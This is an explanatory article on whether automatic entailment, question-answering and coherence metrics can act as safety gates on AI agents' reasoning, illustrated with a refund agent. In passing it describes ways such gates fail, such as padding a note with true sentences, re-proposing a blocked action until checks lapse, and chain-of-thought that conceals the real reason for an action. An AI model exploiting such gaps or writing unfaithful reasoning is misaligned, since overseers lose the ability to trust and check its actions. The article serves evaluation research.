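# Can automatic entailment and coherence metrics serve as safety gates for model reasoning?

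## What would it mean for an automatic metric to act as a safety gate?

Entailment, question-answering and coherence metrics are programs that score text without a human reader. Some score whether a source document supports the text, and others score whether a step in an argument follows from the steps before it. Researchers built most of them to find mistakes in machine-written summaries and similar texts. Newer designs use them as gates for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agent writes out its reasoning, a metric scores it, and the agent goes ahead only if the score is high enough.

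A missed error can do more harm when a metric gates an agent's reasoning than when it scores a summary. Someone reading a summary may notice a wrong sentence, but an agent may send money because of one. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that in tool-using agents, one incorrect intermediate step can compromise later behaviour even when the final answer is right.

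### Entailment and the refund agent

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might read a delivery record dated 9 March, a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a customer's request dated 12 April. It might correctly write that 34 days have passed since delivery (22 in March and 12 in April), but then conclude that the policy allows the refund and issue it.

The grounding text consists of the record, the policy and the request, which someone can use to check the agent's claims. The reasoning chain consists of the sentences the agent writes before it acts. A checker looks for entailment between the two, which means that a reader who accepts one text (the premise) would accept the other (the hypothesis) as true. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes such a pair and assigns a probability to each of three labels. With the delivery record as premise, "The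 parcel arrived in March" is labeled entailment, "The parcel arrived in May" is labeled contradiction, and "The parcel arrived damaged" is labeled neutral, because the record doesn't establish whether it was damaged. Entailment runs in one direction. "The parcel arrived on March 9" entails "The parcel arrived in March", but not the reverse.

Projects have differed on how sure the reader must be. The early guidelines reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) required only that a person reading the premise would infer, with the help of common background knowledge, that the hypothesis is most likely true. The calendar counts as such knowledge, so the two dates entail "34 days have passed". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) released 570,000 sentence pairs, written by people from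 image captions, that first made neural networks competitive at the task. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) points out that the annotators of that corpus had to judge whether the hypothesis was definitely true, while its own annotators judged whether it was very probably true. If a courier's note says the parcel is on the doorstep, a refund agent's conclusion that the customer has it would meet the second standard but not the first.

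People also disagree about the labels. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five annotators relabel 225 pairs from the Stanford corpus, and all five agreed on only 105. When they split three to two, they still rated their confidence at 4.67 out of 6 on average. The study used only pairs that the original annotators had marked neutral, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement about entailment in general. But the disagreement does mean that some pairs have no single right label for a metric to match.

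### Four ways for a step to go wrong

"Good reasoning" covers several properties, and a metric may measure only one of them. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts existing criteria into factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

Groundedness is the narrower form of factuality, and it requires a step to state correctly what the question or the evidence contains. If the refund agent had written that the policy gives customers 60 days, the step would have been ungrounded, but the agent got the date, the policy and the request right. Factuality also covers knowledge from outside the grounding text, such as the length of March, which the survey treats as harder to check when it is common sense.

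The agent's mistake was one of validity, which means whether a step follows from the steps and facts before it. Thirty-four days is longer than thirty, so the agent's conclusion does not follow. Lee and Hockenmaier found two definitions of validity in use for this sort of everyday reasoning. The strict definition requires the earlier steps to entail the new step, while the loose one requires only that they not contradict it. The agent's conclusion fails both. But suppose the agent had written "The customer has waited long enough, so an exception applies". The record neither supports nor contradicts that step, so it is neutral, and a check built on the loose definition would pass it.

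In the survey's sense, a step is coherent if everything it relies on has already appeared, which has little to do with whether the text reads smoothly. "After deducting the courtesy days, the request is on time" is incoherent if nobody has mentioned courtesy days. The survey notes that shuffling a sound chain is an easy way to make an incoherent one, since each step may still be derivable from the question even though its premises no longer come before it. Judgements of coherence are more subjective than the others, because writers leave out obvious steps and there is no agreed rule for which ones they may omit. Two annotation projects differed on whether a chain had to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

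Utility is whether a step helps to reach the right answer. Researchers measure it by checking whether the step is part of a known correct solution, or by letting a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. "34 days have passed" has high utility because that figure should have led to a refusal. "The customer paid by card" could be perfectly grounded and still have no utility.

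The refund chain is therefore grounded and coherent and contains a useful step, but it still ends in a wrong payment. A metric that compared only the stated dates and rules with the record would miss the error. To catch it, a checker has to take the earlier steps and the policy together as the premise and the conclusion as the hypothesis. An NLI model can accept either kind of pair as input, but it may not be equally good at both.

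### Truth and faithfulness

If factuality is measured as groundedness, a chain can meet all four criteria and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose a warehouse clerk mistyped the delivery date as 19 March. The agent would write that the order arrived on 19 March, that 24 days had passed and that the policy allowed the refund. The record entails the first statement, the arithmetic is right and the conclusion follows, so every check passes and the shop pays a refund it does not owe.

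Entailment metrics were designed to check a text against a source, so a gate built on them is only as reliable as that source. *TRUE* (2022), which compares 12 metrics on 11 datasets, defines a text as factually consistent when its factual content agrees with the grounding text, whether or not that content is true in the real world. This definition makes the task manageable because people can determine what a document contains more easily than what is true. Checks of logical validity have the same limit. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, then infers that Texas has more people. The paper's annotation rules count the inference as correct even though the Texas figure is wrong.

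Faithfulness is a separate property. A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it produced the model's answer. Suppose the agent chose the refund because the customer threatened a bad review, and wrote the date arithmetic afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such cases as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written reasoning. Comparing the chain with the record will not expose the shortcut. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) show a model that received a hint and wrote a locally flawless derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. *TRUE* uses "faithful" differently, to mean "consistent with the source", which a summary can be whatever process produced it.

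### From a score to a gate

A gate consists of a score, a threshold and an action. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one sold by the cloud provider AWS. The service gives each model response a grounding score, and the customer picks a threshold between 0 and 0.99. If the score falls below the threshold, the service either blocks the response or only reports the detection, depending on the customer's setting. In the stricter of the service's two tiers, any information that the source does not state lowers the score, even reasonable inferences. In that tier, the refund agent's correct "34 days" would lower its score, but copying the delivery date would not.

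A safety gate depends as much on the action a score triggers as on the score itself. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. Ordinary code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. A "no" counts only when the model puts the probability of "yes" at 0.05 or less. JevAct discards a flagged proposal and asks the agent to try again. For an action that changes a record, it allows only two such revisions, after which the next proposal runs without a check. An agent that proposed the refund three times could therefore get it through. Other designs block by default. In *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants, the agent must abstain or ask the user unless the cited records jointly entail every factual claim in its answer.

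Under JevAct's division of labour, the refund example doesn't need a language model, because a line of code can compare 34 with 30. Entailment metrics are useful for judgments that code can't make, such as whether a customer's rambling message amounts to a request for a refund. The refund example is still a useful test because the right answer is beyond dispute.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) uses a checker that passes a claim only if an NLI model finds that the cited evidence supports it. The model agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 test pairs, so they differed on about nine. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the model passed nine bad claims, stopped nine good ones, or did some of each, and these are very different failures for a safety gate.

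Imagine 1,000 refund decisions, of which 100 are faulty, and a gate that sorts them as follows.

| | Gate passes it | Gate stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 810 (correct pass) | 90 (false alarm) | 900 |
| Faulty decision | 20 (missed error) | 80 (correct stop) | 100 |

The missed-error rate is the share of faulty decisions that the gate lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that it stops, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, or leaves them unchanged. The share of passed decisions that are faulty is a different measure, here 20 of 830, or 2.4%. It is this low largely because most decisions were sound to begin with. If the agent got worse and half its decisions were faulty, about 18% of the passed decisions would be faulty at the same two error rates.

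Plain accuracy is a poor guide because it ranks this gate, which is right 890 times in 1,000, below a gate that passes everything, which would be right 900 times. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given that label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of items in the class that get the label). The gate in the table scores 0.59 on faulty decisions and 0.94 on sound ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.76; the gate that passes everything scores 0.47. Jacovi and colleagues report macro-F1 because their classes are unbalanced. In their data, 98.6% of steps were relevant to the question, and every model they tried on relevance ended up just giving the majority answer.

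The other common summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the metric scores a random sound item higher than a random faulty one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *TRUE* adopted it because earlier studies had mostly reported how well a metric ranked whole systems, which reveals little about individual decisions. AUC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing metrics but less useful for judging a gate, which must have one. Two metrics with the same AUC can miss very different shares of errors at the threshold a team can use in practice.

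Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad it is to miss an error compared with stopping a sound decision. Where *TRUE* needed a threshold, it used the one that maximised the geometric mean of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed. By that measure, a gate that misses 20% of errors and stops 10% of sound decisions is as good as one that misses 10% of errors and stops 20% of sound decisions. A shop that can reverse a wrong refusal with an apology, but cannot recover a wrong payment, would prefer the second gate.

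It also matters whether a gate's error rate is measured per step or per chain. A gate that checks each step and stops the chain at the first failure will stop about 34% of sound four-step chains if its false-alarm rate is 10% per step and the errors are independent.

### Screening and certifying

Screening reduces the number of errors that pass, with no stated limit on how many remain, whereas certifying means giving a limit on the missed-error rate that holds under the conditions of use. AWS promises screening in its documentation, which states that raising the threshold lowers the probability of seeing unsupported content. AWS does not specify how low that probability becomes, and it advises customers who switch tiers to test their thresholds on their own data.

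A gate's threshold does not by itself limit its error rate. JevAct's cut-off of 0.05 does not mean that the gate errs 5% of the time, and *Think Before You Act* cautions that the probabilities from such models are "not guaranteed to be calibrated or correct". *Time and Space* likewise treats its checker's errors as a threat to validity and offers no guarantee. A good test result is not a guarantee either. If a gate caught all 100 faulty decisions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, and even that bound assumes that future faulty decisions resemble those in the test.

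Screening can be useful. The gate in the table removes four-fifths of the bad refunds, which may be enough for a shop that also has people review large payments. Screening becomes a problem when someone treats the screen as a certificate and ends the human review.

We have to use the evidence to decide between two answers. One is that these metrics can certify reasoning, so that a passing score justifies letting an agent act alone. That would require an upper bound on the rate of missed errors, covering invalid steps as well as misquoted facts, that holds for new subject matter, long chains, and text written to score well. The other answer is that the metrics mainly remove gross errors. They would stop an agent that misreads 9 March as 19 March, but would too often pass one that counts 34 days correctly and pays out anyway.

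## How do the metrics turn a text or a reasoning step into a score?

Most of these metrics rely on similar language models. They differ in how they split the text and its source, which pieces they compare, and how they combine the results into one score. How they combine the results often determines whether a text passes with one false sentence among several true ones.

### Entailment, sentence by sentence

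The simplest entailment metric takes the whole source as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score. It did poorly on summaries at first. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one early test, ready-made NLI models got 52% of consistency judgements right, barely better than guessing. In another, choosing summaries by their NLI score could increase the number of errors.

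Laban and colleagues attributed the problem to length. NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, but a news article may have fifty sentences. Their example is a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document does not support. A competitive NLI model given both full texts assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

Their metric, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. This gives a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each sentence of the summary. SummaC takes the largest value in each column, since one good source is enough to support a sentence, and then averages those values:

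score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the summary.

Suppose the refund agent sends its supervisor a four-sentence note. With invented probabilities, the matrix might look like this.

| | "The parcel arrived on 9 March" | "The customer wrote on 12 April" | "The customer wants a refund" | "The policy gives customers 60 days" |
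|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery record | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refund policy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Customer's request | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Largest value | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The mean of the bottom row is 0.74, so the note would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though the policy gives customers only 30 days. The minimum is 0.06, so applying the threshold to the minimum would stop the note. If the agent padded the note with six true sentences that each scored 0.97, the mean would rise to 0.88, while the minimum would stay at 0.06.

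When Laban and colleagues tried both methods on six sets of human-labelled news summaries, the mean reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum only 68.8%, even though the minimum seems the obvious choice for a gate. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound texts that pass and the share of faulty ones that the metric catches, so guessing scores 50%.) The minimum probably did worse because one mistakenly low score on a true sentence gives the whole text a low score.

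A true sentence can easily get such a low score. If the note also contained the true sentence "The customer wrote 34 days after delivery", no row of the matrix would entail it, because one date is in the delivery record and the other is in the request. Even a better NLI model would not help, because a single-sentence premise cannot support a claim that combines information from two sentences. *SummaC* reports tests with two-sentence blocks, which did about as well as single sentences or slightly better, but these blocks join only neighbouring sentences.

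The benefit of splitting texts into sentences depends on the NLI model. With one model, splitting both texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With another, also trained on pairs of nearly identical evidence sentences, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting.

A second version of the metric, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a learned rule. It sorts the scores in each column into 50 bins and weights the counts with parameters learned from 10,000 artificial examples, so it depends less on any single extreme value. It still averages over the summary's sentences, so high scores for the other sentences can still mask a false one.

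### Question answering

If a text agrees with its source, a question about the text should get the same answer from both. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) builds a metric called QAGS on this idea. QAGS picks names and noun phrases from the summary as answers, and a model writes questions to fit them. A second model discards the questions it cannot answer from the summary, and the metric keeps the 20 most probable of the rest. The second model also answers each of these from the source. Each question's score is the word overlap between its two answers, and the summary's score is the average of the question scores.

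In one example, a summary of a rugby match credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The answers share no words, so the question scores zero.

Every stage can add errors. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions and their answers by hand, 8.75% of the questions were nonsensical. The answering model was wrong on 1.75% of questions when it read the summary, but on 32.5% when it read the article. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but the comparison failed to match them. For example, when asked where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, and the metric scored this as a disagreement.

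The choice of answers also limits what the metric can find, because a fact that no question covers goes untested. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of each stage by changing one at a time. The best pipeline had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on validation data. Using only names as answers lowered this to 66.4%, probably because a summary yielded about three names but more than ten noun phrases. Using the weakest question-writing model lowered it to 67.0%. Requiring the two answers to match exactly lowered it to 68.4%, which is why QAFactEval uses a trained model to rate how well they agree.

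Changing the answering model lowered performance by at most 1.8 points, which is surprising given how often the one in QAGS gave wrong answers about the article. This may be partly because the two studies used different models. It may also be because wrong answers that affect sound and faulty summaries alike lower both sets of scores and leave the ranking mostly intact, and Fabbri and colleagues chose a new threshold for each pipeline. A gate that kept its old threshold would stop more sound texts when scores fell.

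QAFactEval gives a question zero if the source cannot answer it, because the answering model might otherwise find the right phrase in the wrong context and return a false match. QuestEval, another question-answering metric, also writes questions from the source and answers them from the summary, so a summary loses points for leaving things out. Fabbri and colleagues think this may confuse consistency with relevance. An agent's note about a refund, for example, doesn't need to repeat the whole delivery record. Q², a 2021 metric for dialogue systems that answer from documents, compares the two answers with an NLI model, which can accept a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

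All of these metrics would have trouble with the refund agent's mistake. From "The policy allows the refund", a question writer might produce "What allows the refund?" Both the agent's sentence and a policy that allows refunds within 30 days give the answer "the policy", so the question gets a full score. The agent's error is about whether the rule applies to this customer, which a question about a noun phrase can easily miss.

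### Checkers trained for the job

A ready-made NLI model was trained on short pairs of sentences, often from a different kind of text than the one being scored. AlignScore, which Zha, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, instead uses a model trained for broader comparisons. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how that model was trained. The training data come from seven tasks: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, text similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Each example is converted into a context, a claim and a label. The label may be a yes or no, one of the three NLI categories, or a number between 0 and 1.

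To score a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the text into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score, and averages these scores over the sentences. A chunk can hold several facts, so a sentence that combines two of them can score well if both are in the same chunk. As in SummaC, the average can still be high when one of the sentences is false.

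AlignScore was trained on about 4.7 million examples. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trains its checker on only 35,000, with 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset and 14,000 new ones. GPT-4 helped produce the new examples in two ways, both meant to teach the checker to combine sentences.

The first way starts from a claim, which GPT-3.5 breaks into atomic facts, the smallest statements it contains. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For "The parcel took six days to arrive", one sentence might give the dispatch date and the other the delivery date. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes both sentences without stating the fact itself, and a second document that omits one. The first document supports the claim and the second probably does not, though they are otherwise alike.

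The second method starts from a document written by a person. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence, and the researchers delete the document's sentences one at a time and check which facts in the summary still have support. On a sample of 80 examples from both methods, the automatic labels matched the researchers' agreed judgement about 79% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for individual researchers. The new examples still helped despite their noisy labels. Without them, the best model's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

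MiniCheck treats neutral and contradiction as one class, "unsupported". A note that the refund agent's parcel arrived damaged would fall into that class, and so would a note that it arrived in May. The checker scores each sentence of a response separately and passes those that score above 0.5. Tang and colleagues observe that most such checkers give scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Adjusting the threshold would therefore give a shop less control over the balance between false alarms and missed errors than a sliding scale suggests.

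If there are several source documents, a sentence counts as supported when any one of them supports it. This rule works for search results, where most pages are irrelevant to a given claim. It is riskier for an agent whose files include both last year's and this year's refund policies, because the old policy can support a claim that the new policy contradicts.

The same text can score well on one of these metrics and badly on another. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (Lin, Menke and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems that write abstracts for biomedical articles. The paper's own system came first on AlignScore (0.762) and MiniCheck (0.890) but fourth on SummaC (0.570), where an older system that copied long passages scored 0.735. The paper's system also reworded its sources the most, so Lin and colleagues rely mainly on AlignScore, which they consider more robust to paraphrase. These results show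 that a threshold chosen for one metric means little for another, though they don't establish which system made fewer mistakes.

### Atomic claims and the strongest contradiction

A text can lose points for contradicting its source as well as for lacking support. HallDetect, presented in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, August 2026), penalizes both. A language model first splits the response into at most ten atomic claims. It is instructed to copy each claim exactly, even an implausible one, so that it does not correct the errors the system is looking for.

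HallDetect then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping windows, from the whole document down to a sentence or a few. An NLI model compares every claim with every window. The score of a claim c is its best entailment minus its worst contradiction, where k ranges over the windows:

score(c) = maxₖ P(entailment | k, c) − maxₖ P(contradiction | k, c)

The two maxima may come from different windows. In the paper's worked example, which uses illustrative probabilities, a mayor says a light-rail extension will shorten commutes, and a response claims the mayor opposed it. The strongest support for that claim is 0.18, from a sentence about a council member who voted against the plan. The strongest contradiction is 0.86, from the sentence about the mayor. The claim therefore scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68, and a reviewer can see which sentence caused it.

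HallDetect combines the scores of a response's n claims by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. It flags the response if the mean is 0.5 or lower. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets the mean to zero, so one contradicted claim is enough to flag a response.

An unsupported claim can still pass if nothing contradicts it. If a response has nine claims that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.60 and the response passes. With two high-scoring claims instead of nine, the mean would be about 0.21 and the system would flag the response. A weak claim lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, but adding high-scoring claims can still raise the mean enough for the response to pass. The system doesn't check any claims beyond the tenth.

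Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on four datasets, using three small language models to extract claims. The ranges below cover the results from all three models. All three figures are for the class of faulty responses, so the missed-error rate is 100% minus the recall.

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 96–100% | 58–64% | 0.73–0.77 |
| Dialogue summaries | 82–95% | 21–22% | 0.33–0.36 |
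| Summaries with planted errors | 86–95% | 53–62% | 0.68–0.73 |
| Biomedical questions | 89–98% | 31–51% | 0.46–0.67 |

On news summaries, HallDetect caught at least 96% of the faulty responses, but about 40% of its flags were false alarms. The same NLI model, run once on the whole document, caught only 52% of the faulty responses, but only 17% of its flags were false alarms. On dialogue, nearly 80% of HallDetect's flags were false alarms.

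A method can get high recall by flagging almost everything, so it is more informative to compare HallDetect with other lightweight methods. One of them, which measures how much a response differs from five alternative versions, caught 98% to 100% of the faulty news summaries with a precision of 53% to 58%. HallDetect's precision on those summaries was about five to seven points higher. It outperformed the comparable methods on three of the four datasets, but not on the biomedical one. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with MiniCheck or SummaC, and they write that it "is not a certified safety system".

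They also do not show whether the gain over whole-document scoring comes from splitting the response into claims or from dividing the source into windows. There is some reason to doubt that splitting the response improves accuracy. When Tang and colleagues split sentences into atomic facts before checking them, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points of balanced accuracy, their own best model lost 1.4 points, and the cost rose two to four times. Splitting does show a reviewer which part of a sentence failed the check.

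### Steps in a reasoning chain

The metrics so far compare a text with a source. In a reasoning chain, each step also has earlier steps behind it. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, introduced a set of 18 scores for such chains. Thirteen of them measure how similar sentences are in meaning, using numerical representations of the text. Two use an NLI model to look for contradictions:

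self-consistency = 1 − max p(contradiction) over all pairs of steps

source-consistency = 1 − max p(contradiction) over all pairs of a step and a source sentence

A single contradiction anywhere in the chain brings either score close to zero. This avoids the dilution that averaging would cause, but it makes false alarms more likely in long chains. A four-step chain has six pairs of steps, and a 20-step chain has 190. If the NLI model wrongly flagged 1% of pairs as contradictions, and those errors were independent, it would flag at least one pair in about 6% of sound four-step chains and 85% of sound 20-step chains.

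Three more scores make up what ROSCOE calls language coherence. Two use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model (here GPT-2, from 2019) predicts the words of a text. ROSCOE inverts it so that a higher score is better. For one score, GPT-2 predicts each word from the whole chain so far, and for the other, from the current step alone. The third is the average probability a classifier assigns to a step being grammatical.

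None of the three metrics measures coherence in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense. The step that refers to courtesy days, which nobody had mentioned, is fluent and grammatical, so it could score well.

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test. It divides each step into premises and a conclusion, using a program that finds who did what in a sentence. It then joins the premises and scores the step by the probability that they entail the conclusion, so a merely neutral conclusion gets a low score. A separate check looks for contradictions between the conclusion and each input sentence or earlier conclusion. On each measure, the chain gets the score of its worst step.

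Strict entailment is a demanding standard for informal writing, where people leave out obvious premises. Prasad and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which measures how much the premises help a language model to predict the conclusion:

information = log p(conclusion | premises) − log p(conclusion)

Suppose the model gives a conclusion a probability of 0.02 without the premises and 0.16 with them. The premises make the conclusion eight times as likely, which is three bits of information using a base-2 logarithm. A similar formula measures how informative a step is by how much it helps predict the chain's final answer. The formula uses the answer the model gave, even if it is wrong, so a step that leads towards a wrong refund can count as informative.

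### The refund chain under two of the scores

The refund agent wrote that 34 days had passed since delivery and that the policy allowed the refund. ROSCOE's self-consistency score compares those two steps and finds no contradiction, because neither includes the 30-day limit. Its source-consistency score compares "The policy allows the refund" with the policy, which allows refunds within 30 days, and finds no contradiction because neither includes the number of days that have passed. The contradiction appears only when the rule, the number of days and the conclusion are considered together. ROSCOE never compares more than two sentences at a time, so the chain would pass even with a perfect NLI model.

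ReCEval can catch the mistake if the agent writes its reasoning out in full: "The policy allows refunds within 30 days and 34 days have passed, so the policy allows this refund." The NLI model then receives both premises together, and they do not entail the conclusion. If the agent writes only "The policy allows this refund", the step contains no premises to test. ReCEval can then only check for contradictions, and because that check works on pairs, it has the same blind spot as ROSCOE.

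The other weakness of a contradiction check is that it gives full credit to every claim the premises leave open. An NLI model's probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction add up to 1, so a score of one minus the probability of contradiction equals the probability of entailment plus the probability of neutral. The invented probabilities below show the effect.

| Premises | Conclusion | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | 1 − contradiction |
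|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates | 34 days have passed | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The 30-day rule alone | The policy allows this refund | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| The rule and the 34 days | The policy allows this refund | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The rule and the 34 days | The customer deserves an exception | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the entailment score passes only the first row. The contradiction score passes every row except the third, so it lets through an exception that the agent made up.

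The stricter, entailment-based score may fail a good step because the agent left out the length of March or some other fact a reader would supply. The information-based version of ReCEval is more lenient, but it scores a conclusion by how predictable the premises make it, and a predictable conclusion can be invalid. For example, the premises "The policy allows refunds within 30 days and 34 days have passed" already contain most of the words in "the policy allows this refund", so they could easily make that conclusion more predictable even though they rule it out.

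## How closely do the scores agree with human judgement?

Researchers test a metric by running it on texts that people have already labelled. For years, they mostly averaged the metric's scores and the human ratings over many summaries from each of several systems, then checked whether systems with higher average scores also tended to have higher average ratings. A metric can do well on that test and still be unreliable on any single text, because its errors on individual texts largely cancel out in an average.

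Suppose two refund agents each write 1,000 notes, and 10% of the first agent's and 20% of the second's are faulty. A metric with an AUC of 0.815 scores every note. If the scores for sound and faulty notes follow normal curves of equal spread, the first agent will get the higher average more than 99 times in 100, so a manager could rely on the metric to choose between the agents. But a gate has to pass or block each note individually, and the metric scores a faulty note above a sound one in nearly one comparison in five.

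### Correlations for single summaries

Fabbri and colleagues therefore correlated scores with human ratings one summary at a time. Some of their results appear below. The datasets in the first three rows use articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose summaries mostly reuse the article's wording. The other datasets use XSum, where a single reworded sentence sums up the whole article.

| Dataset | QAFactEval | QuestEval | SummaC | SummaC-Conv |
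|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FRANK (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| FRANK (XSum) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| QAGS (XSum) | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| XSF (XSum) | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

A straight-line fit to QAFactEval's scores accounts for 46% of the variation in human ratings at best and 8% at worst (these figures are squared correlations). Two other entailment metrics had negative correlations with human ratings on the XSum part of QAGS (−0.20 and −0.34), so they tended to give faulty summaries higher scores.

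A correlation doesn't give an error rate, so Fabbri and colleagues also chose a threshold for each metric and measured balanced accuracy on fresh data. QAFactEval averaged 77.8%, with a low of 63.1% on XSF. Combining it with SummaC-Conv and tuning the mixture on human labels raised the average to 79.5%. Fabbri and colleagues warn that such metrics don't catch every inconsistency when used as a filter.

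### Eleven datasets in 2022

*TRUE* covers more kinds of text. It reduces the human labels in its 11 datasets to a yes or no and measures how well each of its 12 metrics separates the two classes. The three best metrics, with their average AUCs multiplied by 100, were an 11-billion-parameter NLI model that reads the whole source and the whole text at once (81.5), SummaC (81.4) and Q² (80.7). The next best metric reached 72.2. Averaging the top three metrics' scores for each text raised the result to 86.0.

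| Dataset | Kind of text | Sound texts | NLI model | Q² | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summaries | 33% | 89.4 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 82% | 80.5 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| MNBM | Summaries | 10% | 77.9 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | Summaries | 48% | 82.1 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| QAGS (XSum) | Summaries | 49% | 83.8 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34% | 82.6 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
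| Q² dataset | Dialogue | 58% | 72.7 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 39% | 77.7 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 44% | 86.4 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| FEVER | Claims | 35% | 93.2 | 88.4 | 94.7 |
| VitaminC | Claims | 50% | 88.3 | 81.4 | 96.1 |

The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. On the other nine datasets, the ensemble scored between 76.6 and 91.2, and on MNBM it did worse than the NLI model alone. BEGIN is easier than it looks, since counting the words that a response shares with its source scored 86.4 there, slightly more than the ensemble. The same count scored 51.1 on the XSum part of QAGS, which is close to chance.

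All three leading metrics did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens. The NLI model and Q² still had AUCs above 82.5 on sources longer than 500 tokens, so the decline was gradual.

The ensemble helps because the metrics often fail on different texts. In 85% of the cases where it was right and at least one of the three metrics was wrong, only one was wrong and the other two outweighed it. The ensemble helps little when all three fail on the same text, which tends to happen with small changes of meaning. In one example, the source text says French police questioned the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, while the summary refers to claims that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions Q² generated had the same answer in both texts, so the summary scored well.

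### From AUC to false alarms

Turning an AUC into gate behaviour takes an assumption about how the scores are distributed. As an illustration, suppose the scores of sound and faulty texts follow normal curves of equal spread, with means d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(z − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and z depends on the share of faulty texts the gate must catch (1.645 for 95%). An AUC of 0.815 gives d = 1.27. To catch 95% of faulty texts, the gate must then stop Φ(0.38), or about 65%, of the sound ones.

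| AUC | False alarms if the gate catches 80% of errors | 90% of errors | 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.815 | 33% | 51% | 65% |
| 0.86 | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 15% | 25% |

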